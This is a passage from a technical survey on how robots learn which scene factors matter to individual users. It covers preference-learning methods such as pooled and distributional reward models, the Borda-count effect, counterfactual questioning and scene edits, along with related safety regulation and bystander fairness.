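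Lee and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. On a second simulated robot, the full method succeeded in 83.5% of episodes, the new wording alone in 18.8%, and the tint alone in 5.2%. With neither, the average was about 22%, so marking the right object without mentioning the mark lowered the success rate. Success with the full method fell to 26.0% when the tint was faint and to 65.8% when it was solid paint, presumably because the paint hid details that the robot needed for grasping.

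With several cameras, the software sometimes highlighted different cups in different views, which accounted for about half of the failures on the real robot. The photographs also can't show where B wants the handle, and Lee and colleagues leave preferences about space to future work.

### Preferences inside fixed limits

For B and C, the designer has to let preferences affect the movement itself without letting them make it dangerous. Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *Coloring Between the Lines*, describe a feeding robot that does this. Before each bite it has to settle a set of variables v, such as the position of the plate, the posture of the arm and the choice of sauce. Engineers write constraints that every plan must satisfy, for example that the arm can reach its target and hits nothing on the way. Many plans usually satisfy them all. Call the set of these plans S. The robot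 then learns further constraints from the user's answers, such as how much of the view the arm may block, and picks from

$$S_u = \{\, v \in S : v \text{ satisfies every personal constraint of } u \,\} \subseteq S.$$

What the robot learns about u can remove plans from S but never add one, even while it experiments. To learn quickly, it tries the plan in S whose acceptability to the user is most uncertain. In the mug example, the engineers set the rule against hitting the laptop, and the rule against passing over it belongs to C.

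In an online study with 60 participants and five imaginary meals, people preferred the personalised plans to the standard ones at every meal after the first. One participant then had the fifth meal with the real robot. The study is decent evidence that plans can adapt usefully to people's preferences within fixed limits, though it could not test whether the limits were right. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the method's safety depends on how well the engineers write the constraints.

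European product law also puts the manufacturer's limits ahead of the operator's wishes. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer sets the limits of a machine's safety functions as part of a risk assessment. Neither an operator nor the machine's own learning may then change a setting if the change could create a hazard. Manufacturers must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The regulation applies from January 2027, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026).

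### Hazards that a user would wave away

The best argument for keeping users from changing these settings is that one user sees too few cases to judge a rare hazard. Suppose carrying a pan of hot oil through a kitchen ends in an accident once in 10,000 trips. A user who finds the robot's caution annoying and dismisses its warning 200 times has a 98% chance of seeing no accident (0.9999^200). A reward model trained on those 200 answers would treat hot oil as a nuisance factor. A manufacturer with 100,000 such robots, each making one trip a day, would expect ten accidents a day and would almost certainly notice the pattern. The user's honest feedback is therefore nearly worthless for rare hazards, and sensitivity to them has to come from someone with more data.

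A second argument is about responsibility. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. They argue that those who design, make and deploy such a system should answer for the new risk, not the driver. They object to a gap in the law that opened in May 2026, when the EU took machinery and its AI safety components out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to move AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

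However, users know their own kitchens better than a manufacturer who knows only the average one. A rule against carrying hot tea past a low table makes sense in a house with a toddler but is only irritating in a house with two adults. Manufacturers also have a reason to call things hazards when they are only inconvenient or bad for liability, and every rule against such a "hazard" removes plans from S for everybody. People who rely on a robot to eat or dress have the most to lose if S becomes too small.

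Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, warn that robots in care and rehabilitation may put a person's inferred needs above their stated wishes. If this happens repeatedly, people may come to expect the robot to decide. Engineers may not notice, they add, because a robot that takes over more tasks tends to score well on efficiency and compliance. Their argument rests on workshop debates and earlier research, not a new experiment. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) offers some direct evidence from a study of household robots. Involving a third party in the programming or control reduced people's sense of agency more than letting the robot act by itself did. But for caregiving tasks, participants who trusted an outside operator preferred that operator to a robot they had programmed themselves, so the objection to outside control depends partly on whether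 people trust the operator.

These objections are strongest when only the user bears the risk. An adult who wants tea hotter than the manufacturer recommends has a fair claim to get it after a clear warning, but that claim is much weaker when the tea passes over someone else's child.

### Bystanders

A user's reward, R_u, may leave out bystanders' interests entirely. Suppose a user wants the robot to take less care around people who look foreign. For that user, appearance is a signal factor, so an invariance to it is "wrongly imposed" in the sense used so far. The designer should still impose it, because "wrongly imposed" means only that the invariance conflicts with R_u, and R_u doesn't determine how the robot should treat bystanders.

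Germany's 2021 act on vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas includes an invariance of this kind. If an accident is unavoidable and every option endangers human life, the vehicle's system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that the act doesn't define those characteristics, so it is unclear, for example, whether crossing the road illegally counts as one. The act also leaves open whether a car may take the number of people into account. It does not explicitly forbid this, according to the law firm CMS's guide, *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. Kriebitz and colleagues argue that the public sector should settle such questions and not leave them to companies. On that view, the invariance should be the same for everyone, but neither the user nor the company that builds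 it in should choose it.

Crash dilemmas are rare, but the same issue arises more often in ordinary driving, such as in how much room a car leaves for a cyclist or a lorry. Treating people equally requires moving differently around different people. A robot that ignored body height might swing its arm at the level of a child's head, and one that ignored a white cane might plan a path that relies on a blind person stepping aside. The split between skill and choice applies here too. How much a person's safety counts should be invariant to appearance, while the movement that keeps them safe has to depend on their height, their speed and what they can see. Data augmentation also suits person detection, because changing someone's skin tone or clothing never changes the correct label.

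For hazards, a simple rule would let users add caution but not remove it, as Silver and colleagues' nested sets do. C's request to keep full mugs away from the laptop passes easily. The rule isn't enough for bystanders. A shopkeeper who tells a robot not to serve customers in shabby clothes has only removed plans from S, and this is exactly the kind of treatment that the designer should prevent. Personal constraints that involve other people therefore need a further test, in which the designer swaps a bystander's appearance and checks that the constraint C gives the same answer for every plan v and scene x:

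$$C(v, x[\text{appearance} \to p]) = C(v, x[\text{appearance} \to q]).$$

The rule "stay a metre away from everyone" passes this test, but "stay away from anyone in a hood" fails it. "Give more room to anyone with a white cane" also fails if the cane counts as appearance, so someone still has to decide which characteristics to swap.

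## Finding out whether users disagree about a factor

If a designer leaves colour out of the shared invariances, the robot has to ask extra questions to learn each user's taste in colours. Those questions are worthwhile only if users disagree about colour. Training one reward model on everyone's comparisons and checking whether its scores change with colour is an unreliable test of this, because it can hide the factors that users disagree about most.

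### Opposite preferences cancel out

Suppose half of the users always choose a red mug over a blue one, and the other half always choose blue. Let p be the share of answers that favour red, and d the red mug's score minus the blue mug's. The average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d)),$$

which is smallest when σ(d) = p, or d = ln(p/(1−p)). With p = 0.5, the model learns a difference of zero. It would learn the same if nobody cared about colour and everyone picked at random. A designer who sees the zero may decide that colour is a nuisance factor for everyone and randomize it, when in fact every user cares about it.

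If 70% of users always choose red, the model learns d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A robot that maximizes this reward always brings the red mug, which is wrong for the other 30% of users. More comparisons from the same population would not help, because 0.85 is already the best fit. The model would also learn 0.85 if every user chose red seven times out of ten, but then always bringing red would be a sensible policy for all of them.

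### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. The user's identity is hidden context in pooled data, and so is the day of the week if it affects what people want. Their main result describes how a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks any number of options. It uses the *Borda count*, named after a voting rule:

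$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of options and p(a,b) is the probability that a randomly chosen answer prefers a to b, with p(a,a) = ½. The Borda count is an option's average win rate. If every pair comes up equally often and the model can give each option any score, the model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

The proof starts from the fact that the loss is convex, so at its minimum the derivative with respect to each score is zero. Without the small regularization term that they also allow for, this condition becomes

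$$\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)) = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b) = |\mathcal{A}| \cdot BC(a),$$

where û(a) is the learned score. The model's predicted wins for each option must match its actual wins. The left side is the same increasing function of û(a) whichever option we choose, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

This ranking can be surprising. Here is one of their examples, with mugs in place of abstract options:

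| Mug | Value to users | Average value | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Green | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Red | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The users who value green at 1 are among those who don't want blue. Blue has the highest average value, and 60% of users prefer it to either of the others. The model still ranks green first, because users choose green over red more often than they choose blue over red. Without the red mug, blue would come first.

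When hidden context only adds the same kind of independent noise to every option, the model ranks options by their average value. But in general, no method can recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose half the users gain 3 from getting a blue mug instead of a red one, while the others lose 1. The average gain is 1. If the first half gained 1 and the others lost 3, the average would be −1, but each user would still choose the same mug.

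*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the Borda result to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one of the paper's examples, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two answers, even with unlimited data.

They also show that the Borda count can favour mediocre options. Suppose 45% of users want the mug's handle on the right, 45% want it on the left, and 10% want it pointing away from them, which is everyone else's second choice. Pointing away has a Borda count of 0.53 and the other two have 0.48, so the robot points the handle away, though this is the first choice of only 10% of users. Shirali and colleagues found a real case in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an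 electric car. The top answer by Borda count was only the second or third choice of each political group.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and its loss when people prefer a to b is

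$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread suggests that something outside the model's input affects the answers. To summarize this for a whole dataset, they use r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible input explains.

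They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some labels favoured the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the model received no information about which criterion applied. The type of question would have given the criterion away, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. If the method works, r² should be lower for the mixed data than for either criterion alone, and it was:

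| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

An r² of 0.53 appears once for a single criterion and once for the mixture, so there is no fixed threshold below which r² indicates disagreement. A practitioner can compare datasets only by using the same version of the model.

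They then used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. On 187 pairs of one safe and one harmful answer, an ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The ten-score version did so 32.1% of the time when they used its average score, but only 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of its predicted range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This kind of caution suits safety better than taste, since it would lead a robot to bring a mug that few people strongly dislike, which may not be the one user A wants.

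A more basic problem is that the method can't determine the spread for mug colour if the data contain only red and blue mugs and the answers split evenly, because equal means then fit perfectly whatever the spread. The model needs comparisons with other options, such as a chipped white mug, to learn that users often choose even a poor alternative over a blue mug. A wide spread may also come from careless answers, because the method treats noise as hidden context too.

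### One reward per user, or a few for everyone

Even a correct spread doesn't show which users want blue. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) addressed this by giving the reward model a second input z, a short list of numbers that represents the user. An encoder infers z from a few of that person's comparisons, and the model predicts a reward r(x, z). The training objective favors accurate predictions and penalizes values of z far from a standard distribution. The method needs a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no names or demographic data. On language data it outperformed earlier methods by 10–25%.

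This approach can fail because the reward model can learn to ignore z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this by inventing an opposite for each user, with all of that user's answers reversed. When the method failed, the encoder produced nearly the same z for a user and their opposite. Kim and Kim then trained the encoder to give opposites mirrored values of z, and changed how the reward model uses z.

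They tested this on two sets of simulated users. In the first, everyone agreed on the best and worst of four pets but half preferred dogs to cats. In the second, each user judged answers by one of four criteria, such as honesty or helpfulness. These are the accuracies at predicting users' choices with the larger of two language models:

| Method | Dogs or cats | Four criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
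| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Distributional preference learning | 61.0% | 57.7% |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 100.0% | 62.2% |

On the harder task, the 2024 method did no better than ignoring the differences between users, and the 2026 method gained about five points. Anyone who trains such a model can run the same check by reversing a user's answers and seeing whether the predicted rewards change. If they don't, the model is effectively a pooled model. Newer methods for language models, including those in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), are also designed to infer a new person's reward from a few examples, without training a separate model for each user.

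A manufacturer may not want a different reward for every customer, because it has to test each resulting policy. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons, which need software validation and clinical evaluation in the United States. The paper's method, PREC, learns a small number of representative rewards. It first trains an encoder on everyone's recordings without preference labels. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward that best explains their labels and refitting each reward, mainly to the labels of its assigned users.

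The researchers tested PREC on 30 scripted users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 short recordings of simulated walking robots as good or bad. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 on a measure of how well separated the groups' true preferences were, while the best alternative scored 0.27. With two groups, the scores were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.62. Policies trained on three or five representative rewards served users better than one pooled policy or 30 individual ones, both on average and for the least satisfied 30% of users. The individual models did worse because each had too few labels. The advantage of using representative rewards largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

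This is encouraging, but every scripted user's preferences were a weighted sum of the same three features, and real people may not fall into groups so neatly.

The designer can also use representative rewards to check a single factor, such as mug colour, by making two copies of a recording that differ only in that factor and scoring both with each group's reward. If one group's reward scores the blue mug higher and another's scores the red mug higher, users probably disagree about colour. If each group's reward scores both copies equally, colour may be a nuisance factor, but people who agree on everything except colour could also have been put in the same group, where their preferences cancel out again.

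### Asking the same person again

Without knowing who gave which answer, no analysis of a single forced choice can reveal why the answers split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this and show which extra data would help. Code each answer as +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let m_u be user u's average answer to the same question. The variance of m_u across users, which they write as τ, measures lasting disagreement. They show that

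$$P(\text{two users disagree}) - P(\text{one user disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Two answers, Y₁ and Y₂, disagree with probability (1 − E[Y₁Y₂])/2. If they come from different people, E[Y₁Y₂] is μ², where μ is the average of m_u. If they come from the same person, it is μ² + τ. The probability of disagreement is therefore τ/2 higher when the answers come from different people.

This distinguishes the two populations that both produced a score difference of 0.85. In both, two random users disagree 42% of the time. If 70% of users always choose red and 30% always choose blue, no user disagrees with themselves, so τ is 0.84. If every user instead chooses red 70% of the time, users also disagree with themselves 42% of the time, so τ is zero.

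Asking many people the same question twice is enough to estimate τ for a population. With 200 people, the margin of error on the rate of self-disagreement is at most about seven percentage points. Even one person's answers to two different questions are informative, and Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct part of the error in direct preference optimization.

Classifying one particular user takes more repeats. A user who doesn't care about colour picks the same colour ten times out of ten with probability 2/1024, or about 0.2%. But if a designer tests 500 users on ten factors each, and nobody cares about any of them, chance will produce about ten apparent preferences. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a user who wants blue picks it all ten times only 60% of the time. Counting nine matching answers out of ten as a preference raises this to 91%,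 but also raises the false alarm rate to 2.1%.

The repeats should swap the mugs between left and right, since somebody who always picks the left one would otherwise seem to care about colour. They should also be far enough apart that people don't answer from memory, because the formula assumes that a user's answers are independent.

People can give different answers when they judge the same thing twice. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one annotator rated visibility in 232 images in May and again in August, and changed 54% of the exact labels. However, 89% of the images that received a visibility rating both times kept the same broad grade of good or poor, so coarse questions may give more stable answers. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) describes a similar test after five months, in which the correlation was 0.788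 between a person's old and new judgments and about 0.67 between different people's judgments. Some of the disagreement between people therefore came from lasting personal differences, but much of it did not.

### Offering "no preference" and adding a cost

Asking a user the same question repeatedly doesn't show whether they have no preference or one that keeps changing. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" button makes it possible to distinguish the two. In their simulations, a simple rule could reliably choose whether to average the answers, personalize or ask more only when it had both repeated answers and the button. All their data were synthetic, and people may also press the button because they are tired or find the question unclear.

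The designer can test the same thing through behaviour by adding a small delay to one option. Suppose users know that the robot needs ten seconds longer to fetch the blue mug than the red one. Users who don't care about colour will all take the red mug. In a population divided over colour, many of those who like blue will wait. The designer then moves the delay to the red mug, to check that people are responding to the delay itself. This works even with anonymous answers, because the delay makes the two populations choose differently.

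Suppose the answers without any cost split evenly. With perfectly attentive users, the tests would give these results:

| Reason for the even split | Changes answer on repeat | Presses "no preference" | Takes blue despite the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody cares about colour | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Half want blue and half want red | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Everyone wants blue for tea and red for coffee, but the question doesn't mention the drink | 50% | 0% | 50% |

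Careless users can produce the third pattern too, so the designer should include a few questions with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a clean mug and a broken one.

If the delay is too long, people with real but mild preferences will avoid it and look indifferent, so it's better to try several delays. If a user's preference for blue is worth w_u seconds of waiting, the share who still take blue at a delay of c seconds is the share with w_u > c. Repeating this with the delay on red shows the distribution among users who prefer red. Delays also indicate how strong preferences are, which ordinary comparisons don't, although a patient person and a busy one may care equally about colour and still wait for different lengths of time.

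### When the answer depends on the situation

In the third row of the table, users seem to disagree with one another and with themselves, but they all want the same thing once the drink is known. A designer can fix this by giving the reward model the missing context. To check whether context is the cause, the designer can repeat a question with the whole scene fixed, and then with one part changed. If users answer consistently in the first case and all change their answers in the same way in the second, the apparent disagreement comes from context.

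Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, study a robot arm near a stove. When the stove is off, the arm's distance from it hardly matters. When the stove is hot, the arm should keep away. They start with simple features φ_i(s), such as distance to the stove, and learn a *calibrated feature* φ′_i that adjusts each one to the state s of the scene. In their experiments the reward was a weighted sum:

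$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i \, \varphi'_i(\varphi_i(s), s).$$

The weights θ_i describe how much the user cares about each feature in general, and the calibrated features describe when that feature matters. User C's rule fits this form well because distance to the laptop matters only when the mug is full.

To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows the user two scenes and asks in which one it respects that feature better, for example by keeping its arm a suitable distance from the stove. The user may answer that they are equal. If the stove is off in both scenes, "equal" is the right answer no matter how far away the arm is, and the model learns to be invariant to distance only when the stove is off.

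In tests with simulated users and an arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, they compared this with a method that learns shared features from several training tasks. When one feature depended on context, both methods first received 100 training questions. The new method then needed a tenth as many preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and was up to 15% more accurate with only five to ten comparisons. This was partly because the researchers specified which feature depended on context and used all 100 of the new method's questions on it. When all three features depended on context, the new method's lead was smaller.

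Some of the learned features still changed with distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty, so they lacked an invariance they should have had. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing scenes at random, which can leave important situations out of the training questions. A designer could include more pairs in which the stove is off, and use "equal" answers to check that distance no longer affects the score.

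In a study, 12 people taught the robot how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from the stove. They then rated how well the model matched their own wishes, since there was no correct answer to compare it with. They rated the calibrated features above the unadjusted ones after only 25 questions, and ratings improved again at 50 but levelled off by 100.

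Participants also differed in what they taught. For distance from a person, six shared a general preference and the other six described five variations of it. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. Adding temperature to the model's input would remove some of the apparent disagreement about the stove, but people who all know it is hot may still want the robot to react differently.

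## Asking a user what matters with counterfactual examples

A designer who knows that users disagree about a factor still has to find out each user's view. In a pilot for *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (DFA), Peng and colleagues tried the obvious method, which is to show people a list of factors and ask which ones matter for the task. The task was for a simulated robot arm to pick up one object and put it on another. None of the five participants identified the right factors more often than chance.

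Two of them listed too many features. For a task such as putting a flower on a pan, they included both objects' colours as well as their shapes, because they couldn't tell whether colour would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For a task such as putting an object on a blue pan, they chose the target's colour but not its shape, because they didn't consider that the target could have been something other than a pan. A robot that followed the long lists would miss some invariances, and one that followed the short lists would impose some wrongly.

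DFA requires users to imagine less. After the robot fails, DFA shows the user what the robot would have done if one thing in the scene had been different.

### From a failure to a question

Suppose a factory has trained a robot on ceramic and metal mugs. Its new owner says "get my mug", and the robot, which has never seen a glass mug, crashes into the coffee table. The owner confirms that this was a failure and steers the robot through the task once. The software then edits the starting scene, for example by recolouring an object or removing it, and runs the unchanged policy in each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy do what the owner did:

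$$\min_{s} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\left[\, c_{ij}(s) \neq c_{ij}(s_0) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_t(s) - a_t^h| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every step } t.$$

Here s_0 is the scene in which the robot failed, s is an edited copy, and c_ij is the value of attribute j of object i, such as the material of the mug. The policy's action at step t when it starts from s is a_t(s), and the owner's action at that step is a_t^h. The sum counts the attributes that differ between the two scenes. The software picks the scene with the fewest changes among those in which the policy stays within ε of the owner's actions at every step.

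If the change didn't have to be as small as possible, the software could turn the living room back into the factory. The policy would succeed there, but the owner wouldn't learn which change made it succeed. Peng and colleagues adapted the idea from image classification, where researchers look for the smallest change to a picture that alters a classifier's output.

Changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough to turn the failed run into a successful one. The user sees both runs and says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the software copies the demonstration once for each material on its list, keeps the recorded actions, and fine-tunes the policy on the original and the copies. This is ordinary data augmentation with a factor chosen by the user. If the material should matter, the software makes no copies. The cycle repeats for as long as the user reports failures.

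### One failure, two answers

Suppose two users, E and F, own the same robot and the same glass mug. E treats all mugs alike, but F wants a glass one for iced coffee and would send a ceramic one back.

| Step | User E | User F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Fetches the glass mug | Fetches the glass mug |
| Smallest edit | Glass to ceramic | Glass to ceramic |
| "Should the material matter?" | No | Yes |
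| Training data | The demonstration and a copy for each other material | The demonstration only |

The first two rows are identical, so no analysis of these recordings could distinguish E from F, and the robot has to ask. If it augmented the material for F as well, it would learn that a ceramic mug satisfies F's request equally well.

The drawback of this protection is that F's robot has to learn about glass mugs from one example and will probably need more, while E's single demonstration turns into many.

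In Peng and colleagues' example, the second user doesn't consider the glass object a mug. That user would be unlikely to demonstrate fetching it, so the disagreement might show up in the demonstration, before anyone asks about material.

### What the participants did

In the main study, 20 people aged 18 to 35 each answered questions about 12 tasks in three simulated domains. In the simplest, an agent moved to a coloured goal. In another, it had to pick up a key and unlock a door before reaching the goal. The third was the robot arm from the pilot. Every task differed from training in some way, such as an object's colour, the presence of a distractor, or the position of the goal. The goal's position was not on the list of factors.

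Participants first had to identify what caused the failure. They did this significantly better when they saw a counterfactual than when they saw only the failed run (p < 0.001 in all three domains), and the gain was largest for the arm, which had the most factors to choose from. The description of the procedure is unclear about whether the same people answered both with and without counterfactuals. If they did, some of the gain may come from looking at the failure a second time.

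A user who knows what made the robot fail must still decide whether it should matter. To study that decision, the experimenters gave participants either a broad goal (go to any goal object) or a narrow one (go to the blue object). When an edit broke a narrow goal, for example by turning the blue object red, participants rejected it 79% of the time. Their answers also differed significantly between broad and narrow goals, so they were not calling everything irrelevant.

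But the word "blue" was in the goal participants had just read. The study shows that people can usually work out what is relevant to a stated goal. It can't show that users hold different goals, because the experimenters created the differences. It also doesn't measure how well people judge relevance to preferences they have never put into words. They may do better than 79%, since they already know their own taste in mugs, or worse, since user F may not think about glass until the ceramic mug arrives.

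An oracle, a program that always acts correctly, supplied the demonstrations in place of the participants. Real people's demonstrations vary more. For example, if F steers the arm around the left side of a vase and the policy would have gone around the right, the actions may differ by more than ε in every edited scene, in which case the search will find nothing to ask about.

Peng and colleagues then measured how much the answers helped with fine-tuning. They compared four ways of choosing which factor to augment: at random, correctly as often as participants had without counterfactuals, correctly at the higher rate participants reached with counterfactuals, and always correctly. More accurate choices led to more efficient learning. However, they tested only tasks in which the changed factor was irrelevant, so the comparison measures the benefit of finding a nuisance factor but not the harm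 of augmenting a signal factor, which is what would happen to F after a wrong answer.

### Errors over several factors

A 79% rejection rate means that participants accepted an edit that broke the goal about one time in five. DFA then wrongly imposes an invariance. A user who cares about five factors needs all five answers to be right. If errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.79^5, or about 31%, and for ten factors it is 9%. Each answer would have to be right 98% of the time for the user to have a 90% chance of keeping all five factors.

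Asking again helps, and the rule for combining the answers matters more than the number of questions:

| When the system augments a factor | One signal factor survives | All five survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After one "doesn't matter" | 79% | 31% |
| After at least two out of three | 89% | 55% |
| Only after two out of two | 96% | 80% |

Requiring two matching answers is better than taking a majority of three because it risks missing an invariance rather than adding a false one. If people also recognise nuisance factors 79% of the time, the strict rule augments only 62% of them, and the robot needs more demonstrations to learn to ignore the rest. This trade-off is usually worthwhile because missing invariances are easier to repair than false ones.

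The table assumes that a person who errs once is no more likely to err again. If instead the same 21% of people misunderstood the question every time and the rest never did, 79% of users would keep all five factors, and asking again would not change their answers. The true share is probably somewhere between 31% and 79%, so the 31% figure is best read as a warning about how errors add up.

### What the search can't find

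DFA needs a list of the factors that might matter and an editor that can change each one. Both are easy to provide in a simulator. In a real kitchen, the software would have to redraw the camera image convincingly and predict every later image as the policy moves through a scene that doesn't exist. Peng and colleagues expect advances in image editing to help, but acknowledge that cluttered scenes may be hard to describe as a list of factors. They assume only that the list contains some of the relevant factors. If the mug's weight caused the failure but isn't on the list, the user won't get a useful question about it.

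The search is exhaustive, so the computation grows quickly with the number of attributes changed. The software has to run the policy for each edit, and four objects with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours allow 432 edits that change one attribute and 78,944 that change two. Peng and colleagues reduced the work by first checking whether an object's presence affected the policy.

A more awkward limitation is that DFA can ask about colour only if the policy responds to colour. Suppose the policy ignores colour because the factory randomized mug colours during training. The robot brings user A the nearest mug, which is red, and A demonstrates fetching the blue one. Recolouring the mugs doesn't change the policy's behaviour, so it can't satisfy the constraint. The search may instead find that removing the red mug works, and ask A whether the red mug's presence should matter, which would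 be confusing to someone who just wanted the blue mug.

DFA is therefore much better at finding missing invariances than wrongly imposed ones. To find the latter, a designer could show A two scenes that differ in colour but in which the robot behaves identically, and ask whether it should have behaved differently.

Yes-or-no answers are also too coarse for many preferences. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, a yes-or-no question about colour can't express a partial invariance like user D's. The problem is worse because the user sees an example of one value and the software applies the answer to all of them. User E watched the robot pick up a ceramic mug and said that material didn't matter. If the list of materials also includes paper, the robot will learn that a paper cup is fine too. Showing E two or three of the more unusual materials before making the copies would catch some of these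 cases.

### Asking for reasons

Instead of waiting for a failure, a robot can ask people to explain their choices. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, added two kinds of question to ordinary comparisons. After choosing between two examples, a person also compares them feature by feature ("which colour do you prefer?") and describes in words which features mattered. The reward is a weighted sum with one term per feature, and training minimizes

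$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{example}} + \beta\,L_{\text{feature}}.$$

Both parts are Bradley–Terry losses, one for whole examples and the other for single features. Setting β to 0.5 worked best.

The method infers a user's invariances from their descriptions. If the user doesn't mention a feature, the method assumes that it didn't affect the choice and swaps its values between the two examples. Say user A prefers a blue mug with its handle on the left to a red mug with its handle on the right, "because it's blue". The method adds a second comparison, in which A prefers a blue mug with its handle on the right to a red one with its handle on the left. If the two examples differ in m unmentioned features, a single answer yields 2^m − 1 new comparisons. If they differ in six features and the user mentions one, that is 31 new comparisons. The method swaps only the values that appear in the pair,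 so it doesn't assume that A would be equally happy with a mug lying on its side.

This depends on people mentioning everything that matters, and they may stop at the main reason. Suppose someone wants a blue mug and, less strongly, one without a chipped rim. They choose an intact blue mug over a chipped red one and say only that it's blue. After the swap, the method asserts that they prefer a chipped blue mug to an intact red one. This may well be true, since colour matters more to them. But with b as the weight on blue and r as the weight on an intact rim, the loss on the two comparisons is now

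$$-\log \sigma(b + r) - \log \sigma(b - r),$$

which for any b is smallest at r = 0. Both labels are right, and the model still learns that chips don't matter.

In simulations with mushrooms that had six features, the full method learned more accurate rewards from fewer examples than comparisons alone, especially when only one feature mattered. It also did better on 20 sets of flight preferences that people described in words, after a language model turned each description into a relevance mask. In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, the responses again favoured the full method. These participants also worked from assigned rules, and they calculated how tasty each mushroom was before choosing.

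The results on effort are mixed. People who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences, felt more frustrated and took longer than people who only compared mushrooms. Those who compared features and also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in any of these. The 2024 paper attributes this to describing what matters feeling more natural than judging every feature. But the group that wrote descriptions seems to have done everything the other group did and more, so chance differences between groups of 12 people are at least as likely an explanation.

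*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) collects people's reasons while they demonstrate the task. People attach physical markers to the objects that matter and say what they are doing, such as "pick up the cup". Markers are easy to use, but a marker on a cup shows that the cup matters, not whether its colour does, so the user has to say "the blue cup" to convey that.

### Letting the user edit the scene

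User C, who doesn't want full mugs to pass over the laptop, might show this by pushing the arm aside. But the push also moves the arm away from everything near the laptop and makes the route longer, so the robot can't tell which change C wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests that C move the laptop instead. In a virtual copy of the scene, the robot repeats the same motion while C drags objects around until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion hasn't changed, the edit must be about the object C moved.

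The researchers tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop, where only the laptop mattered. When they corrected the robot's motion, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop, a model given hand-designed measurements, such as the distance from the gripper to each object, learned roughly the right rule. Two graph networks, which had to learn such relations, learned to avoid too wide an area. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers supplied "no preference" examples with a closed cup, and the graph networks did well, with almost no error for the closed cup.

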